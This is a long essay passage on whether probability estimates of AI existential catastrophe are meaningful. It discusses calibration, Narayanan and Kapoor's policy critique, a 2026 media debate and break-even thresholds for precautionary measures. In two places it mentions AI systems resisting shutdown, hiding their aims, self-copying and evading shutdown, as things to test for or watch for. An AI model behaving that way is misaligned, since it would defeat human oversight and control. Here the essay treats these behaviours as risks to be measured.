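The person who put a tenth of the weight on their own 60% and the rest on the pool's 5% ended up at about 10%. They can't check whether that figure is calibrated before acting on it, because calibration is how well probabilities match frequencies across a set of forecasts, and there is no set of past AI catastrophes to compare it with.

Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group ended at a 20% chance of a catastrophe by 2100 and the skeptics at 0.12%. The chance of no catastrophe was therefore 80% for the concerned group and 99.88% for the skeptics, so reaching 2100 without one would favour the skeptics by a likelihood ratio of only 1.25. Someone who had trusted the groups equally would then be just 56% confident in the skeptics. A catastrophe would favour the concerned group by 167 to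 1, but if it caused extinction, nobody would survive to use that evidence.

### What people mean by "calibrated"

"Calibration" sometimes refers to a forecaster's record on other questions. A good record shows skill, but applying it to extinction assumes that the skill carries over. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of forecasting methods by the research organisation RAND, warns that good calibration on short-range questions may not carry over to forecasting AGI. It also finds no empirical basis for deciding whether knowledge of AI or skill at forecasting should count for more. However, it slightly overstates the case against experts because it repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken claim that experts' predictions looked like everyone else's.

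People may also use "calibrated" to mean that a set of forecasts is coherent, so that the probabilities don't contradict one another. Suppose someone gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2050 and, if it does, a 10% chance of catastrophe by the same date. That person can't also put the overall risk of catastrophe by 2050 at 2%, because the other two answers imply at least 9%. Anyone can run this check today, and it often exposes a number that the forecaster hasn't thought through. But a coherent forecaster can still be badly wrong, because a set of answers can be consistent whether it puts the risk at 0.01% or 99%.

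If someone has no record and gives no related forecasts, calling their 10% calibrated adds nothing except that they sincerely believe it.

### Why small probabilities are hard to check

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and a rival gives each of them 0.1%. The chance that none of the events happens is 5% (0.99³⁰⁰) if the forecaster is right and 74% (0.999³⁰⁰) if the rival is.

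| Events that happen, out of 300 | If each has a 1% chance | If each has a 0.1% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 74% |
| One | 15% | 22% |
| Two or more | 80% | 4% |

If none of 300 events happens, the evidence favours a 0.1% chance for each over a 1% chance by about 15 to 1. So 300 events are usually enough to distinguish between those two probabilities. Distinguishing 0.1% from 0.01% equally well would take about 3,000. With only 30 events, we would learn very little from seeing none happen, because the chance of that would be 74% even if each had a 1% chance.

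The events also have to be independent. Three hundred questions about disasters that AI might cause next year would mostly depend on the same few facts, such as how capable the systems become and how well companies control them. In the extreme case where either all 300 disasters happen or none does, we would see none 99% of the time if the 1% forecast is right and 99.9% of the time if the 0.1% forecast is right. Asking the same question every year would give more independent events, but it would take 300 years to collect 300 of them.

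### The case against using these estimates in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these problems make the numbers unfit for government. They compare such forecasts to announcing an 80% chance that aliens will land within ten years, which nobody would take seriously without asking for evidence. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways: by pointing to similar past cases, by deducing it from an accepted theory, or by having a record good enough that people trust the forecaster's judgement. They think all three fail for AI existential risk.

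They apply a political standard, under which a government that limits people's freedom, for example by restricting the open release of AI models, owes those people reasons they couldn't reasonably reject. They don't think "a forecaster said 10%" is such a reason. They don't object to researchers or companies making these forecasts, and they support forecasting milestones such as AI's effects on the economy.

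Narayanan and Kapoor argue that extinction caused by AI has no suitable reference class. Car insurers can estimate a driver's risk from similar drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that these estimates might vary by 20% depending on the data used. It is harder to find similar cases for political events, and harder still for an extinction caused by AI. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons, because none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

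Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no reference class yields a precise figure. That is a reason to give a wide range, but it doesn't make a low estimate any safer than a high one. They also say that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase existential risk, which is itself a forecast with no better reference class than the ones they reject. They answer in a footnote that the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable rule about who has to persuade whom, but it doesn't make the risk smaller, and the people an AI catastrophe would kill haven't agreed to that risk.

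No accepted theory connects computing power or training methods to a loss of control. For asteroids, by contrast, astronomers can extrapolate the frequency of large impacts from thousands of observed small ones, and physics gives a rough idea of how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

The best reply is to break the question into parts, as Carlsmith did, because researchers can test some of the parts, such as whether AI systems resist shutdown or hide their aims, even though they can't test the whole. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees a similar advantage in AIRO, which also forecasts much smaller AI disasters. We will be able to observe those, and they may tell us something about the larger risks. This resembles the astronomers' method, but the extrapolation is far less secure. A large asteroid does the same thing as a small one, only with more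 energy, whereas an AI system that takes power might do things that no earlier system could. An estimate based on a decade of small accidents could therefore be much too low, or too high if people learn from each accident.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overstating tiny risks, so no forecaster has proven skill at estimating them. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, unless it is below 1%, in which case G reports 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 100% and the two forecast different events, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure of F getting the better log score, and around a trillion with the Brier score.

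That depends on how we design the test. If F and G forecast the same events, luck affects both, and their scores differ only on events with less than a 1% chance. About 100,000 forecasts are then enough with either score. If every question is about such an event, one or two thousand are enough. So we could test whether a forecaster exaggerates small risks in general by asking about rare industrial accidents or extreme weather. Ordinary tournaments don't do this, and 38 resolved questions from the XPT are far too few. Passing such a test wouldn't show skill at forecasting AI catastrophe in particular, so Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still holds on that narrower point.

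Their claim that scoring rules reward inflated estimates is weaker. The log score gives an infinite penalty for a wrong 0%, so they think someone with a range of estimates should report the high end. But under a proper scoring rule, people get the best expected score by reporting the mean of what they believe. Someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1% should therefore report about 0.5%. As a ratio, that is much closer to 1% than to 0.01%, but it is also the right probability for that person to use.

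### Declining to estimate

A government that refuses to put a number on the risk still has to decide whether to require safety tests or fund research. If it does nothing, it acts as it would if it thought the risk was too low to matter. The mathematician Tim Gowers similarly had to make a decision without knowing how worried he ought to be. *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026) explains that he agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety research because the stakes were high enough that he wanted many people to think about the risk.

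Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible. That is a good rule for choosing what to do first. But if governments applied it to every policy, they would reject any that is worthwhile at a 5% risk but wasteful at 0%, and so would treat the risk as zero for those policies. The reader who said uncertainty cuts both ways proposed the obvious addition of checking that the chosen policies would also be good ones if the risk is high.

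A government also can't work out which precaution to take from uncertainty alone. A commenter quoted in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* objects that we don't yet know what kind of technology we would need to regulate, so the only available restriction is a blanket ban on AI research, which would do harm and would also stop safety research. There are options short of a ban, such as evaluations and reporting rules for the largest models. But the commenter is right that a frightening probability doesn't justify a particular policy without a separate argument for it.

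Narayanan and Kapoor republished the essay in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new preface that makes a more modest claim. They say they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and that Narayanan himself advises LEAP. They mainly want policymakers to recognise that these numbers, unlike almost every other forecast policymakers see, don't come from a validated method. Anyone who has followed how people produce the numbers should agree.

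### The argument of September 2026

People began discussing the essay again because of a post on X. In early September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". Journalists and bloggers spent the following weeks arguing about whether the public should believe such estimates.

Some articles changed the forecast by accident. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger correctly but then describes the forecast as a 10% chance by 2030. *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (Irish Times, 2026) gives the same deadline and attributes the figure to a whistleblower at Anthropic. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% chance within ten years would imply only about 4% by the end of 2030, so the mistake more than doubles the forecast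 for that period. The event being forecast can be just as unclear. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, objects to the title phrase, which he takes from another participant in the debate, and asks what could be as bad as human extinction. A forecast that covers permanent disempowerment would be clearer if it named that outcome.

The main complaint was that a percentage makes a guess look like a measurement. Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that when a senior scientist says "10%", the public assumes the number is based on expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists in the COVID pandemic could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-tested biology, but nobody has the equivalent for AI extinction. He concedes that such probabilities can help people compare and update their beliefs, but thinks insiders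 should warn the public in words.

Describing a risk only in words hides disagreement, though. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, considered herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%, which baffled experts. They use the story as an example of how differently people interpret the same number. But if she had only called herself an optimist, without giving the number, everyone would have assumed she thought the risk was tiny. Writing "this is my personal judgement, and no data or tested model supports it" beside the number is a better way to address Gold's worry.

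Shendruk adds that combining experts' forecasts just turns many baseless numbers into one. That would be true if the forecasts contained no information. If they contain a little, pooling them still helps, though it can't add evidence that nobody has. In the Irish Times, the philosopher Carissa Véliz says that predictions vary widely because we are clueless. Yet she also thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth. That is a less explicit probability judgement, and someone completely clueless would have no basis for it.

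Others distrusted the numbers without dismissing the danger. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* calls the estimates spitballing because nobody has a framework for producing them, but it also criticises people on the left who assume the warnings are only marketing. Harford quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped invent modern AI, saying that 10% is "not unreasonable" and that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate. These statements are consistent, because a person can think 10% is a fair summary of what they know while admitting that they know little.

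This suggests that outsiders should treat any one insider's figure as a single opinion, and a wide spread of opinions as a sign that the question is open. The writer Richard Hanania points to the quartiles of AI Impacts' fourth survey (1%, 10% and 25%) and concludes that the field can't agree on anything. Someone replied to his post that 2% and 17% call for much the same policy, which is to try to reduce the risk by a few orders of magnitude. Whether the two figures do justify the same policy depends on how much it costs.

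### Forecasts include the response

Another reply to Hanania pointed out that some optimists give low estimates because they expect governments to regulate AI or even ban the most dangerous kinds. Using their estimates to argue that regulation is unnecessary would then be a mistake.

Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 90% chance that governments impose strict rules, in which case the risk is 0.2%, and a 10% chance that they don't, in which case it is 8.2%. Her overall estimate is 0.9 × 0.2% + 0.1 × 8.2%, or 1%. A legislator who votes against the rules because her estimate is only 1% has misunderstood her, since she thinks the risk would be 8.2% without them. Similarly, if a forecaster's estimate is low because she expects safety researchers to solve the problem, it is not a reason to stop funding them.

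One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers compares this to an asteroid heading for Earth. If astronomers were certain we would deflect it, the probability of extinction would be close to zero, but it would be absurd to cancel the deflection for that reason. We could still calculate the risk if nobody acted. For AI, a decision-maker can compare the risk under two policies that someone might actually choose, such as a testing requirement and the present rules. The reader thinks probabilities are useless for AI because companies make their systems controllable partly to sell them, so there is no natural baseline without safety work. But comparing two policies doesn't require that baseline.

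*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends conditional forecasts, since an unconditional forecast of 20% gives little indication of whether a course of action would change the risk. The condition needs careful wording. Governments may regulate mainly after frightening accidents, so the worlds in which they don't regulate may be ones where AI turned out to be fairly safe. Asking "how likely is catastrophe if there is no regulation?" could then produce a low estimate even if regulation would prevent many disasters. It is better to ask how the risk would change if the government decided against regulation and everything else up to that point stayed the same.

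Publishing a forecast can affect the outcome. RAND's example is Moore's Law, an observation about the growth of computing power that chip companies adopted as a target and so helped make true. A high estimate of AI risk may lead people to take precautions that make it wrong, while a low one may encourage complacency. If no catastrophe happens, that doesn't show a high estimate was unreasonable when it was made.

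### Finding the point at which a decision changes

Forecasters often report far more precision than they have. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, Robins (2026) says his estimate was 3.38% a year earlier. An estimate that can rise fivefold in a year is too uncertain to justify two decimal places, so a rounded figure with a range is more informative.

To get a range, we can repeat the calculation with other inputs that a reasonable person might choose. The person whose own estimate was 60% gave it a weight of 10%, but weights from 1 in 101 up to 25% were defensible. If other ways of choosing forecasters and pooling their forecasts would give between 2% and 10%, then with a linear pool the lowest combination gives about 3% and the highest about 23%. This range shows how much the answer depends on choices that the evidence doesn't settle, and isn't a confidence interval around some true probability.

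The next step is to find the probability at which a decision would change. A measure is worth its cost if the expected harm it prevents is larger. If it costs C, reduces the risk by a fraction f, and would prevent a loss of L, it is worthwhile when the probability of catastrophe without it exceeds

C / (f × L).

Suppose a government counts an existential catastrophe as equal to the death of all 8.2 billion people alive, values each life at $1 million, and ignores future generations. L is then $8,200 trillion. Suppose also that nobody expected the measure, so the 3% to 23% range already describes the risk without it. The table gives the thresholds.

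| Cost of the measure | Threshold if it cuts the risk by a tenth | Threshold if it cuts the risk by a hundredth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 trillion | 0.12% | 1.2% |
| $50 trillion | 6.1% | 61% |

The $1 trillion measure passes at every estimate in the range, whether it cuts the risk by a tenth or a hundredth, so further argument about the probability wouldn't change that decision. The $50 trillion measure fails at every estimate if it cuts the risk by only a hundredth. If it cuts the risk by a tenth, the decision depends on the estimate, because the threshold of 6.1% falls within the range of 3% to 23%. The central estimate of 10% favours the measure in that case, but a different choice of weights could reverse the result.

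The effect of the measure matters as much as the probability of catastrophe. If the measure is a tenth as effective, the probability needed to justify it is ten times as high. If it would increase the risk, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect of restrictions on AI development, no probability of catastrophe justifies it, and a higher probability makes the measure worse. People who disagree about a pause may therefore learn more by discussing what it would do than by comparing their estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Gowers values a 0.1% reduction in the probability of extinction at more than eight million expected lives, which is correct if he means 0.1 percentage points. It is hard to know whether any particular research programme would achieve that reduction.

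Leaving out future generations makes the result easier to defend. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if extinction counts as a nearly infinite loss because it prevents all future lives, even a tiny probability justifies any cost. RAND's review raises the same concern about arguments that it is always safer to overprepare. It adds that some costs of precaution are easy to overlook, such as rules that only large companies can afford to follow, or inventions that nobody pursues. A fair calculation includes these costs in C.

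Some decisions don't need a threshold. The review observes that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, and it recommends investments that would be useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as government staff who can evaluate AI systems. Even a correct number can leave out what a planner most needs to know. Harford describes a mainframe company that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but didn't ask whether that power would be in mainframes or in laptops and games consoles.

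### A model report

A published estimate should contain enough for a reader to check it, pool it with others and tell when it is out of date. The date matters even over a few weeks. AIRO's median for a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 was 6% on 10 September 2026, while Harford's column, finished later, gives less than 5%. The person in the running example might report their estimate as follows, with all figures illustrative.

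| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Event | Existential catastrophe caused by AI, meaning human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's future prospects, including lasting disempowerment |
| Deadline | End of 2100 |
| Independent impression | 60%, including an allowance for the model being wrong |
| Pool and rule | 5%, the linear pool of 100 people's independent impressions with equal weights (median 3%, log-odds pool 2%) |
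| Weights | 10% on the independent impression and 90% on the pool, as a judgement, with no relevant track record or unshared evidence to justify more |
| All-things-considered estimate | 10% |
| Range | 3% to 23%, from pools of 2% to 10% and weights of 1 in 101 to 25% on the independent impression |
| Response assumed | A 60% chance that governments impose strict rules; the risk is 6% if they do and 16% if they decide not to |
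| Date | 7 October 2026 |
| What would change it | A finding by an independent evaluator, before the end of 2030, that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown outside a test. This has a 15% chance and would raise the estimate to 20%; without it, the estimate would fall to about 8% |
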